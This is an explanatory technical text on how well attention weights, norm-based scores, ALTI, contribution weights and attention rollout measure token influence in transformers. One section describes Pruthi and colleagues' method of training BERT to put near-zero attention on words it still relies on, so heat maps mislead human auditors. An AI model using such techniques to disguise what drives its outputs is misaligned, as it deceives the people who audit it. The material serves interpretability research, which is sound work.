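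Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention weight until the prediction changed, and compared this with removing them in order of the gradient with respect to each weight. In every model that mixed words before attention, the gradient order changed the prediction sooner in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In the models without mixing, the attention order did as well as the gradient order or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's result for their simpler network.

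### Training a model to hide its attention

The 2019 experiment that bears most directly on transformers is by Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. They chose words that a model needs for its task and trained it to give those words little attention. If $m$ is the total attention weight on the chosen words, the training adds a penalty to the usual loss:

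$$-\lambda \ln(1 - m)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty is 2.30 when the chosen words get 90% of the attention and 0.01 when they get 1%. One of the models was BERT, a transformer without a causal mask. It predicts from the last hidden state of a special classification token, so Pruthi and colleagues penalised the attention from that token. They also blocked attention between the chosen words and the rest of the text, so that information from the chosen words could not pass into the hidden states of other words.

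| Task for BERT | Accuracy without the chosen words | Ordinary training: accuracy, attention on the words | With the penalty: accuracy, attention on the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon (words that reveal gender) | 95.0% | 97.2%, 13.9% | 97.2%, under 0.001% |
| Gender of a biography's subject (pronouns) | 72.8% | 100%, 80.8% | 99.9%, under 0.001% |
| Sentiment, with an unrelated sentence added (the review itself) | 50.4% | 90.8%, 59.0% | 90.6%, under 0.001% |

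In the last task, a model that ignored the review could only guess. BERT still got nine in ten right with almost no attention on the review, so it must have used words with attention weights close to zero.

Pruthi and colleagues found that simpler models could still use words with small attention weights in two ways. In a model that didn't mix information between words, the vectors of the chosen words grew longer during training, which made up for the small weights. An LSTM moved the information into the states of neighbouring words. When the researchers set the weights on pronouns to zero, the LSTM still identified more than 99% of genders correctly, while the model without mixing fell to about 50%.

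They also showed three graduate students heat maps from LSTMs that classified people as physicians or surgeons. With ordinary attention, the students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated attention, they judged that it had influenced none, although the model still relied on gender. The sample is tiny, but the result illustrates how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

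The experiment shows that low attention is poor evidence that a model did not use part of its input, especially if the developer has a reason to mislead an auditor. It does not show that attention weights are similarly misleading in ordinary models, because ordinary training doesn't include such a penalty.

The correlation values from the LSTM experiments don't carry over to transformers, because those models had one set of attention weights per text and a large transformer has more than a thousand at every position. The explanation for the correlations probably does carry over, since transformers also mix information between words. The way attention works gives further reasons to expect the claim that attention weights explain a prediction to fail in transformers.

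### A large weight can have no effect

An attention head multiplies each weight by a projected value vector, so the weight alone doesn't determine what a token adds. Take a model with one head and one layer that classifies a film review. Let $a_t$ be the weight on token $t$ and $y_t$ the number that the final layer produces from the token's value vector. The review's score is $f = \sum_t a_t y_t$, and a positive score means a positive review. If we remove token $t$ and rescale the other weights to add up to 1, as Serrano and Smith did, the score falls by

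$$f - f_{\setminus t} = \frac{a_t}{1 - a_t}\,(y_t - f)$$

The effect depends on the weight and on how far the token's value is from the weighted average, which is $f$ itself. Here is a case with three tokens and a score of 2:

| Token | Weight | Value $y_t$ | Fall in the score when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 7 | 1.25 |
| C | 0.2 | −3 | −1.25 |

Token A has by far the highest weight but no influence. B and C have equal weights but push the score in opposite directions. Attention weights cannot show this difference because they are never negative.

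Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived what two standard attribution methods calculate in a one-layer transformer. One multiplies the gradient for each token by the token's embedding. With a single head, their formula reduces to

$$a_t\,\big[\,y_t + s_t\,(y_t - f)\,\big]$$

where $s_t$ is the token's score before the softmax. The first term is the token's direct contribution, and the second reflects the fact that changing a token also changes the weights. The other method, LIME, replaces random words with a placeholder and fits a linear model to the results, much as ContextCite does with deleted sentences. For long texts, its score for a word is approximately

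$$\tfrac{3}{2}\,\big(a_t\, y_t - a^{\circ}_t\, y^{\circ}_t\big)$$

where $a^{\circ}_t$ and $y^{\circ}_t$ are the weight and value of the placeholder at the same position. Both formulas contain $a_t$, which helps explain why attention partly agrees with other methods. But both also contain $y_t$, which can be zero or negative. (They disagree with each other too. LIME compares a word with the placeholder, so its result depends on the choice of placeholder.)

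In one example from Lopardo and colleagues, a review contains the words "questionable" and "popular". Every method rated "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the embedding marked it as negative. Attention ranked "popular" first, using either the average or the maximum over heads.

Their model has no residual connection or feed-forward layer, and the formula for LIME assumes that no word occurs twice, so neither formula applies exactly to a real language model. The underlying problem still affects real models, since every softmax attention head computes a weighted sum of value vectors. Some methods try to correct for it by measuring the value vectors as well as the weights.

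### Different weights can give the same output

In the example above, weights of 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49 would also give a score of 2. One number is not enough to determine three weights. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that different weights can also produce the same output in real attention heads when the text is long enough.

Suppose a head attends to $n$ tokens and its value vectors have $d$ entries. Its output fixes at most $d$ independent combinations of the weights, and requiring the weights to sum to 1 fixes one more. This leaves at least $n - d - 1$ independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps every weight positive. In *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a head with 128-entry value vectors and a window of 2,048 tokens has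 at least 1,919 such directions.

Like Jain and Wallace's search, the proof leaves open whether the model could produce the other weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) makes this objection. A head with short keys can produce only a limited range of weights, so whether a second set is available depends heavily on key length.

Brunner and colleagues also proposed a correction, effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. In BERT, whose value vectors have length 64, effective and ordinary attention were identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and agreed less as texts got longer. Effective weights can be negative, which makes them hard to read as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a different projection that keeps the weights positive and adding up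 to 1.

The non-uniqueness of attention weights is a weaker objection than the one about value vectors. It means we can't work out the weights from the head's output, but we can directly read the set the model computed. We can't infer from the existence of another set what would happen if we deleted a token, which would also change the hidden states at other positions.

### A position holds more than its own token

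In later layers, a head attends to hidden states that already contain information from other tokens. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each hidden state in BERT. A token's median contribution to the state at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth, and 10.7% after the twelfth and last. In the last two layers, some other token was the largest contributor at 30% of positions.

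A linear transformation of the last hidden state still recovered the original token 93% of the time. So it is reasonable to label a late-layer position with its word, but a head attending to that position may also use information from other words.

In the football report, a head in layer 19 of Phi-3.5-mini gave a high weight to "21". By that layer, the state at "21" could also contain the information that Rackers kicked the field goal, so some of the influence of "Rackers" would appear as attention to "21". Adding up the weights over whole sentences should reduce this problem, because most of the mixing in BERT was between nearby tokens. It would not help when information from an earlier sentence has moved into a later one.

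### Why attention sinks form

Many heads give most of their weight to an attention sink, a token with little content that is often the first one in the text. The likely reason is that softmax weights must add up to 1. For example, a head that detects repeated names has nothing to detect at most positions, but it cannot set all its weights to zero. It can get nearly the same effect by putting 98% of its weight on a token whose projected value vector is close to zero, which leaves only 2% for all other tokens combined.

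*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that softmax attention models need sinks for tasks in which they should respond only to a certain trigger. If so, a head with some other way to switch itself off should not need a sink. Gated attention is a recent design that multiplies a head's output by a learned factor. Its developers describe it as free of sinks, which fits the prediction.

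Sinks may also prevent oversmoothing. Each attention layer averages information across positions, and over many layers this can make the hidden states too similar to tell apart. A head that attends mainly to a sink adds little to this averaging. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) considers sinks both as a way to switch a head off and as a way to prevent oversmoothing, and compares them with heads in which each token attends mostly to itself. The two explanations are compatible because a head that is switched off also mixes very little.

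The first token is a convenient sink in a model with a causal mask because it is the only token that every position can attend to, and its hidden state cannot depend on the rest of the text. How a model learns to use it is less clear. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) attributes the sinks in GPT-2 to a single circuit, meaning a group of components that work together, while *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) links their formation to the geometry of the hidden states.

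Similarly, BERT's middle layers give a lot of attention to the separator tokens that mark the ends of sentences. This peak disappeared in Brunner and colleagues' effective attention, so most of that weight had no effect on the heads' output.

A sink can give a source a high attribution score just because the source contains it, as the opening sentence of a document might. Leaving out the sink token solves this. Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 would be a mistake, because a head that was switched off would then count as much as an active one.

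### Averaged attention in recent language models

A common baseline for language models is the simple average of attention weights over all heads and layers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested attention-based scores and report that they were accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others.

The variation between these models suggests that the relation between attention weight and influence depends on what each model has learned, since they all use the same kind of attention. The average counts every head equally, so it could reflect influence well in a model whose influential heads also have the most distinctive weights, and badly in one where heads with little effect on the output dominate the average. Models may also differ in how much attention goes to sinks. Nobody seems to have tested which of these differences matters most.

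Attention weights can contain useful information even if their average gives a bad result. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of combining the weights of Llama 3.1-8B on 350 questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of all layers, located the answer in the passage little better than chance, scoring 0.147 against 0.113 for random guesses (1 is perfect). The paper's own method, which takes the highest weight from any head in each layer and multiplies these values across layers, scored 0.601.

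Finding the answer in a passage tests whether a method identifies supporting text, and Lan and colleagues scored each method only at its best step in each response. But they also removed tokens in order of their scores and measured how much harder the text became for the model to predict. The gap between removing the most and the least important tokens was 0.118 for their method and 0.039 for rollout. Both methods used the same attention weights, so the difference came entirely from how they combined them.

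Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) take a similar position in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*. They note an earlier proof that attention weights cannot be Shapley values, but they use the weights, together with gradients, as inputs for calculating Shapley values.

In hybrid models such as Kimi K3, averaged attention also misses any information that moves through layers without attention weights. Good results on an older model are therefore weak evidence that averaged attention will work on a new one. Anyone who wants to rely on it should first compare it with the effects of deletion on a sample of prompts from the new model. AT2 uses such deletions to learn which heads to weight more heavily.

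## Measuring what each token adds to an attention layer's output

Attention weights do not account for the projected value vectors. Since 2020, researchers have proposed several measures that do, first using the vectors' length and later their direction as well. We can compare these measures by hand on a head with four tokens and two-entry vectors.

| Token | Attention weight | Projected value vector | Length of the vector | Weight times vector |
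|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | (−0.4, −0.3) | 0.5 | (−0.20, −0.15) |
| 2 | 0.25 | (4, 0) | 4 | (1, 0) |
| 3 | 0.20 | (0, 3.75) | 3.75 | (0, 0.75) |
| 4 | 0.05 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | (0.04, 0.03) |

The vectors in the last column add up to the head's output, (0.84, 0.63), which has length 1.05. Token 1 has the largest attention weight, but its vector points directly opposite the output and makes it shorter. The cosine similarities between the four vectors and the output are −1, 0.8, 0.6 and 1. Token 4 therefore ranks first by cosine similarity, but it contributes only 0.05 to the output's length of 1.05.

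### Weight times length

The simplest correction, which Kobayashi and colleagues proposed in 2020, multiplies the attention weight by the length of the projected value vector:

$$\lVert a_{ij}\tilde v_j \rVert = a_{ij}\,\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert$$

In the example this gives 0.25, 1.00, 0.75 and 0.05. Token 2 now leads and token 1 falls to third place.

To test whether lengths vary enough to matter in a real model, Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT. Within a head, the lengths typically differed from their average by about 22%. For the separator tokens, which get a lot of attention, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the heads that attended most to a separator tended to give it the shortest vectors. The product of weight and length was small, and little information came from these tokens. For ordinary words, the correlation was close to zero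 (−0.06).

BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words by giving them shorter projected value vectors. The rarer a word was, the longer its vector tended to be (rank correlation 0.75), whereas attention weight had almost no relation to rarity (0.06). Someone who looked only at the weights would conclude that BERT treats "the" much like any other word.

Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a model to translate German into English and used its attention to match each English word with a German one. In the best layer, matching by weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and matching by weight times length gave 25.0%. Two programs built for word matching had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. Human annotators supplied the correct matches, so the test shows that lengths help to find corresponding words. It does not measure how removing a word changes the translation.

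### The residual connection and normalisation

In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) extended the measure to include the residual connection's vector and the normalisation that follows in BERT.

Normalisation looks like an obstacle, because it divides by a number that depends on all the tokens at once. But that number is the same for every part of the sum. If $y = \sum_j y_j$ is the vector before normalisation, then

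$$\text{LN}(y) = \sum_j \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma \; + \; \beta$$

Here $m$ is the mean of a vector's entries, $s(y)$ is the standard deviation of the entries of the whole sum, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The decomposition is exact for the run that produced $y$. It doesn't predict what would happen without one of the tokens, since $s(y)$ would then change too. In a current model, the projected value vectors already include normalisation, and the residual vector is added unchanged.

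Kobayashi and colleagues used this decomposition to calculate how much of a position's new vector comes from other positions. The result depends heavily on how much of the layer the calculation includes.

| What the measure includes | Share from other positions, BERT-base | Share from other positions, RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
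| Weights, with the residual connection assumed to supply half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weights, lengths and the actual residual vector | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| All of these and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Attention rollout uses the assumption in the third row, which greatly overstates how much a single layer mixes the tokens in these models. The low shares may explain why other researchers could replace the attention patterns of many BERT heads with uniform ones and lose almost no accuracy.

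Other tokens can matter even when their share is 19%. The residual vector includes information that earlier layers collected from other positions, and a small addition can determine which word the model predicts. When a position held a mask token, which hides a word that BERT has to guess, the share rose to between 19% and 30% in the middle and later layers.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), in which Mohebbi and colleagues introduced Value Zeroing, tested the measures on grammar. In "The pictures of Martha [blank] not disgust Anne", the choice between "do" and "does" depends on the word "pictures". BERT chose correctly in 96% of such cases, so it must have been using cue words like "pictures". Raw attention weights identified the cue words less well than random scores did. Multiplying the weights by vector length improved the result considerably, but adding the residual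 connection and normalisation made BERT appear not to use the cue words at all. A measure that describes the layer more completely can therefore be worse at identifying sources. A likely reason is that the blank's own vector then takes most of the score, leaving little for other words.

### Distance to the output

Length cannot distinguish a vector that points towards the output from one that points away from it. To include direction, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, measured how far each token's vector is from the layer's output. Their method is ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions). Let $T_j$ be everything that token $j$ adds in the decomposition above, with the attention weights included, and let $y$ now stand for the output of the whole attention step. The score for a single layer is

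$$c_{j} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - T_j \rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - T_k \rVert_1\big)}$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, so $\lVert y - T_j \rVert_1$ is the Manhattan distance between $y$ and $T_j$. A token scores above zero only if its vector is closer to the output than the zero vector is.

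In the four-token example, leaving out the residual connection and normalisation, the output has a Manhattan length of 0.84 + 0.63 = 1.47. Token 2 adds (1, 0), which is 0.16 + 0.63 = 0.79 from the output, so it scores 1.47 − 0.79 = 0.68. Token 3 scores 0.51 and token 4 scores 0.07. Token 1 scores 0 because its vector is 1.82 from the output, which is more than 1.47. Dividing each score by their total gives 0, 0.54, 0.40 and 0.06 for tokens 1 to 4.

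Ferrando and colleagues gave two reasons for replacing length. First, the hidden states of these models point in roughly similar directions, but the vectors $T_j$ are spread much more widely, so direction distinguishes them. Second, Timkey and van Schijndel had found that a few dimensions in the same kinds of model have very large values, and ordinary length gives these dimensions even more weight because it squares each entry. If a vector has one entry of 10 and a hundred entries of 1, the large entry makes up half of the sum of squares but only 9% of the sum of absolute values. ALTI therefore uses Manhattan distance.

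They tested each choice separately with BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on four datasets, removing words and recording the effect on the predicted class. They combined the layers by rollout to get one score per word. Using distance instead of length improved both comprehensiveness and sufficiency in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. For BERT on IMDB film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.148 to 0.286. Replacing ordinary distance with Manhattan distance raised it further, to 0.308. Manhattan distance usually helped in the other combinations too, but much less than the switch from length to distance.

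Distance penalises a token for adding too much. Suppose the output is (1, 0), and one token added (2, 0) while another added (−1, 0). The first token is at distance 1 from the output, the same as the zero vector, and the second is at distance 2. Both score 0, although the first added twice the output. The large residual vector makes such an extreme case unlikely in practice. A score of 0 also does not distinguish a token that was irrelevant from one that worked against the output.

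### Projection onto the output

Cunningham and Muça Cirone presented a measure without these problems at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It asks how far each token moves the output in the direction the output finally takes. The contribution weight of token $j$ is the dot product of its weighted vector with the output, divided by the squared length of the output:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{(a_{ij}\tilde v_j) \cdot o_i}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2}$$

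Since $o_i$ is the sum of the weighted vectors, the contribution weights add up to 1:

$$\sum_j c_{ij} = \frac{\big(\sum_j a_{ij}\tilde v_j\big) \cdot o_i}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = \frac{o_i \cdot o_i}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2} = 1$$

Writing $\tilde v_j \cdot o_i$ as the two lengths times the cosine similarity, and cancelling one factor of $\lVert o_i \rVert$, gives

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij} \times \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \times \cos(\tilde v_j, o_i)$$

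The contribution weight is the attention weight times the relative length times the cosine similarity with the output. Of these three factors, only the cosine can be negative, and a token with a negative contribution weight opposes the output. For token 1, the contribution weight is $0.50 \times (0.5/1.05) \times (-1) \approx -0.24$.

| Token | Attention weight | Cosine with the output | Weight times length | ALTI's distance score | Contribution weight |
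|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −1 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.24 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Unlike cosine similarity, the formula also accounts for how strongly the head attends to the token and how long the token's vector is compared with the output. To measure how much this omission matters in Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone computed contribution weights for millions of token pairs in educational web pages, then checked how much of the variation in those weights each of the formula's factors, or each pair of them, could explain.

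| Factors multiplied together | Variation explained, first token | Variation explained, all other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 7.9% | 44.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 51.8% | 2.8% |
| Attention weight and relative length | 15.7% | 57.9% |
| Attention weight and cosine similarity | 61.1% | 83.4% |
| Relative length and cosine similarity | 72.5% | 2.1% |

For every token except the first, cosine similarity alone explains almost nothing, even though this is the similarity between the very vectors that the head adds up. It is useful only in combination with the attention weight, and then it is more useful than length. (These percentages describe how the parts of the formula relate to the whole. They are not evidence that the formula measures influence.)

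The same definition works for a layer with many heads if $o_i$ is the sum of all the heads' outputs. The contribution weights then add up to 1 over all tokens and heads, so a head that adds little to the layer's output gets a small share, whereas a plain average of attention weights counts every head equally.

A token with a contribution weight of zero can still change the output. If one token adds (2, −3) and another adds (0, 3), the output is (2, 0), and the second token's contribution weight is 0 because its vector is perpendicular to the output. Without that token, the output would be (2, −3), which points 56 degrees away from (2, 0). The projection measures only how much a token adds along the output's final direction, so it ignores perpendicular components that cancel.

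### Removing tokens by their contribution

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested four measures: attention weight, weight times length, weight times length divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute value of the contribution weight. They used Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B on texts of up to 512 tokens, drawn from school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and educational web pages (FineWeb-Edu).

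For each head, the researchers averaged a token's scores over its own position and all later ones. They then set the projected value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero and ran the rest of the model with the altered states. They repeated this in every layer. To measure their version of comprehensiveness, they recorded the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For sufficiency, they removed the lowest-scoring tokens instead.

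Contribution weights did best for all four models on the mathematics problems, at every removal rate, and attention weights did worst. Including length improved the results, though including direction helped most. The ranking was nearly the same on web pages, apart from some removals of high-scoring tokens in DeepSeek-7B. With Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers also removed low-scoring tokens during tests such as MMLU (exam questions) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions). They could remove a larger share of tokens before accuracy fell when they chose them by contribution weight.

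The paper shows the gains only as curves, without giving numbers, so their size is hard to state. The test also suits the method because it zeroes the same vectors that contribution weights measure, much as random deletions suit ContextCite.

The treatment of attention sinks is a more serious question. In the main experiments, Cunningham and Muça Cirone excluded sinks by never removing a token whose cosine similarity with the first token was above 0.95, so that they could compare the measures on tokens that carry meaning. When they allowed sinks to be removed, removing the tokens with the highest attention made the models collapse at once, while removing those with the highest contribution weight made them deteriorate gradually.

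They treat the collapse as an error in attention's ranking, which put sinks first. But a measure scores well on comprehensiveness when the tokens it ranks highest are the ones whose removal does the most damage, and by that standard attention ranked the sinks correctly. Contribution weights gave low scores to tokens that the models could not work without. Removing the lowest-scoring tokens caused a similar problem in Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks. Most of the measures ranked some of them as unimportant, so the model's performance dropped early in the removal. The advantage of contribution weights therefore holds for ordinary tokens, which are the ones that matter when attributing an answer to passages of a document.

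### What sinks do to the output

How can a token with a small contribution be indispensable? The measurements partly support the usual account, in which a sink's projected value vector is too short to matter. In Llama-3.1-8B the first token received 70.8% of the attention on average, but its average contribution weight was 0.142, about a fifth as much. (The table gives identical figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, which may be a copying error. In the 1-billion-parameter model the contribution was larger, at 0.243.)

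The vector of the first token, the attention sink, is short, but it points partly against the direction the other tokens share. Its cosine similarity with the other tokens' projected value vectors was about −0.2, whereas those vectors had an average similarity of about 0.2 with each other.

The four-token example shows the effect in an exaggerated form. Treat token 1 as a sink with weight $a$, and let the other three keep their proportions. Their weighted average is (2.08, 1.56), which has length 2.6. Token 1 has length 0.5 and points exactly the other way, so along the direction of the other tokens the output measures

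$$2.6\,(1 - a) - 0.5\,a = 2.6 - 3.1\,a$$

At $a = 0.5$ this length is 1.05, as before. It reaches zero at $a \approx 0.84$, where the sink cancels the other tokens completely, and is 0.5 again when the sink gets all the attention. The output is shortest when the sink gets most of the attention but not all. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found the same kind of curve in Llama-3.1-8B, although real sinks cancel only part of the other vectors. The example also suggests why a sink can have a positive average contribution, because the output points in the sink's direction once the sink's weight passes 0.84.

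They then shrank the first token's value vector step by step in layers 2 to 30 without changing its attention weight. Perplexity rose steadily, so the short vector does affect the model's predictions. Their explanation is that a head gives small weights to many irrelevant tokens. The contributions from these tokens point in similar directions, so they add up, and the sink cancels the sum.

The evidence for this purpose is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Without the sink's vector, the outputs of weakly active heads fall within the range of directions that the other tokens' vectors occupy, but this is almost inevitable because each output is then a positively weighted sum of those vectors. Shrinking the whole sink vector also removes the part that is perpendicular to the other tokens' vectors. A model trained with a nearly constant vector in place might get worse without it, whatever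 the vector was for.

Sinks also differ from model to model. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined models that process images and text. In those whose layers attend to the whole input, sinks in the image received 29–77% of the attention within the image but contributed only 3–16% of the output's length. Removing them barely changed the output's direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.98).

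In Gemma-4's sliding-window layers, which cannot attend to the sink in the text, the image sinks had value vectors of ordinary length. The cosine similarity between the layer's output with and without these sinks was only 0.02 to 0.67. Discarding every token with unusually high attention would therefore be harmless in some layers but would remove real contributions in others.

### From a layer's output to the answer

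All these measures describe an attention step, but the user wants to know what influenced the answer. Contribution weights share this weakness with Value Zeroing. If a layer's output is (10, 1, 0) and the first dimension has no effect on the answer, a token that supplied the 10 still has a contribution weight of 0.99. The token that supplied the 1 has a weight of only 0.01, even though the 1 determines the answer.

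Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that ALTI has a related limitation. It ignores the classifier on top of the transformer, so it gives the same scores for every class. In *NormXLogit*, Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2024) make the same criticism of almost all methods that decompose a model's vectors. The measures also stop before the feed-forward layer, which can amplify or suppress what attention added.

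Direct logit attribution multiplies each contribution by the unembedding matrix to show which words it directly makes more likely. This is reliable only if the contribution survives until the last layer. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) reports a case in a small four-layer model where it does not. Nearly all of one first-layer head's output remained in the residual stream after the second layer, but in the third layer six of the eight heads wrote vectors in the opposite direction and together erased about 91% of it. When the researchers kept these six heads from reading the first head's output, 91% of it remained after the third layer's attention step, compared with 12% normally.

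Direct logit attribution gave misleading results for the erased head. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the method credited the head with favouring that word over "top". But the credit stayed the same when Janiak and colleagues fed the head unrelated text, so it could not have come from the sentence. This result concerns one head in one small model, and it is unclear how common erasure is in large models.

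A token can also influence the output by changing the attention weights at other positions. Suppose a head in a later layer would give two sentences scores of 1 and 0 before the softmax, and so weights of 0.73 and 0.27. An earlier token then adds a small vector to the state at the receiving position, which changes the query and raises the second score from 0 to 2, so the weights become 0.27 and 0.73. The second sentence gets a large contribution weight in that head, but the earlier token gets none for this change. In the football report, the word "shortest" in the question could have this kind of influence on which number the model retrieves.

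Finally, deleting a token changes the attention weights of the others, because the weights have to add up to 1. In the four-token example, setting token 1's vector to zero lengthens the output by 24%, from 1.05 to 1.30, as its contribution weight of −0.24 predicts. Deleting the token instead doubles the other three weights and gives an output of length 2.60. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* defends zeroing the value vector because deleting a token's whole input vector changes queries and keys, so the two outputs being compared no longer come from the same attention pattern. That is a good reason to zero the value vector when studying a layer, but a user who asks what would happen without a sentence is asking about deletion.

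Cunningham and Muça Cirone addressed some of these objections in their removal experiments by zeroing the vectors, running the whole model, and measuring its predictions. The results therefore include the effects of the feed-forward layers, any erasure by later heads, and changes in the queries and keys of later layers. On average, tokens with larger contribution weights matter more to the model's predictions, even though the measure is calculated one layer at a time.

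The experiments don't answer the objection about deletion. When the researchers zeroed a token's vector in a layer, the token kept its key and its share of the softmax there, so the other attention weights in that layer stayed the same. The experiments also didn't test the attribution of a particular answer. Each score was an average over up to 512 positions, and perplexity was measured over the whole text. A sentence that mattered only for the token "21", with a contribution weight of 0.8 at that position and zero at 499 others, would average 0.0016 and rank near the bottom.

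## Combining attention across layers

A language model has dozens of attention layers, and the measures above cover one layer at a time. By the late layers, the state at "21" in the football report may already contain information from "Rackers", so a method has to trace attention back through the earlier layers to measure how much each word contributed to the answer.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, showed the problem in a small model. They trained a six-layer transformer without a causal mask to predict whether a sentence's missing verb is singular or plural, using the last hidden state of a classification token. To measure influence, they replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then compared the ranking of words by influence with the ranking by the classification token's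 attention. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer and between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five. Above the third layer, the attention weights were almost uniform.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input. The simpler one is attention rollout. Let $A_\ell$ be the attention matrix of layer $\ell$, averaged over heads, so that row $i$ holds the weights that position $i$ gives to every position. A layer adds the result of attention to the vector that was already there, and rollout assumes that the two contribute equally:

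$$W_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I), \qquad R = W_L\, W_{L-1} \cdots W_1$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection. The entry $R_{ij}$ is the share of position $i$'s final state that rollout attributes to input token $j$. Each row of $W_\ell$ sums to 1, so each row of $R$ does too.

Take a model with two layers and three tokens, in which both layers have the attention rows (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Averaging with the identity matrix gives

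$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying matrices amounts to multiplying the weights along each route and adding up the routes. Information from token 1 can reach the last position by three routes. It can stay at position 1 in the first layer and move in the second, it can go through position 2, or it can move to position 3 at once and stay there:

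$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.25 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.205$$

Token 2 has only two routes, because the causal mask prevents it from passing through position 1:

$$0.1 \times 0.75 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.155$$

The last token keeps the remaining 0.64. So tokens 1 and 2 get different scores, even though the last token attends to them equally in both layers. Part of this difference is reasonable, because position 2 gives half of its attention to token 1. Its state after the first layer therefore contains information from token 1, which a head that attends to position 2 can pick up.

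### Attention flow

The other method, attention flow, treats each entry of $W_\ell$ as the capacity of a link. A token's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and the output position if nothing else used the links. A route can carry no more than the smallest capacity along it, and routes that share a link share its capacity.

In the example, every route from token 1 contains a link of weight 0.1, and no two routes have a link in common. The maximum flow is therefore 0.3 for token 1 and 0.2 for token 2. For token 3 it is 0.8. (Each token's flow is a separate calculation, so the scores don't sum to 1.)

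On the verb task, both methods agreed with the replacement test much better than the last layer's raw weights did, with correlations of 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow, compared with 0.29 for the raw weights. But the first layer's raw weights reached 0.69. For a DistilBERT model trained to judge sentiment, Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients instead, and all three methods had correlations below 0.15.

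*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that neither attention rollout nor attention flow had been tested against correct answers that are independent of the model. The objection is fair if the aim is to find words that people would call relevant, but a replacement test on the model itself is the right kind of test for measuring influence. The same paper left attention flow out of its experiments because it takes so long to compute. Doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation needed for flow by about 16 and for rollout by about 4.

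### Early tokens have more routes

Neither of the models Abnar and Zuidema tested had a causal mask. They warned that in a model with one, both methods would be biased toward the first tokens of the text, and suggested correcting the scores for this. People often applied rollout to such models without this correction.

Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, worked out how large the effect can be. A route from token $s$ to the output position $t$ passes through one position per layer and can never move backwards in the text. With $L$ layers, the number of such routes is

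$$N(s,t) = \binom{t - s + L - 1}{L - 1}$$

For $L = 2$ and $t = 3$, this gives three routes from token 1 and two from token 2, as in the example. A 28-layer model has 28 routes from the token just before the output position and about $3 \times 10^{27}$ from a token 100 positions back.

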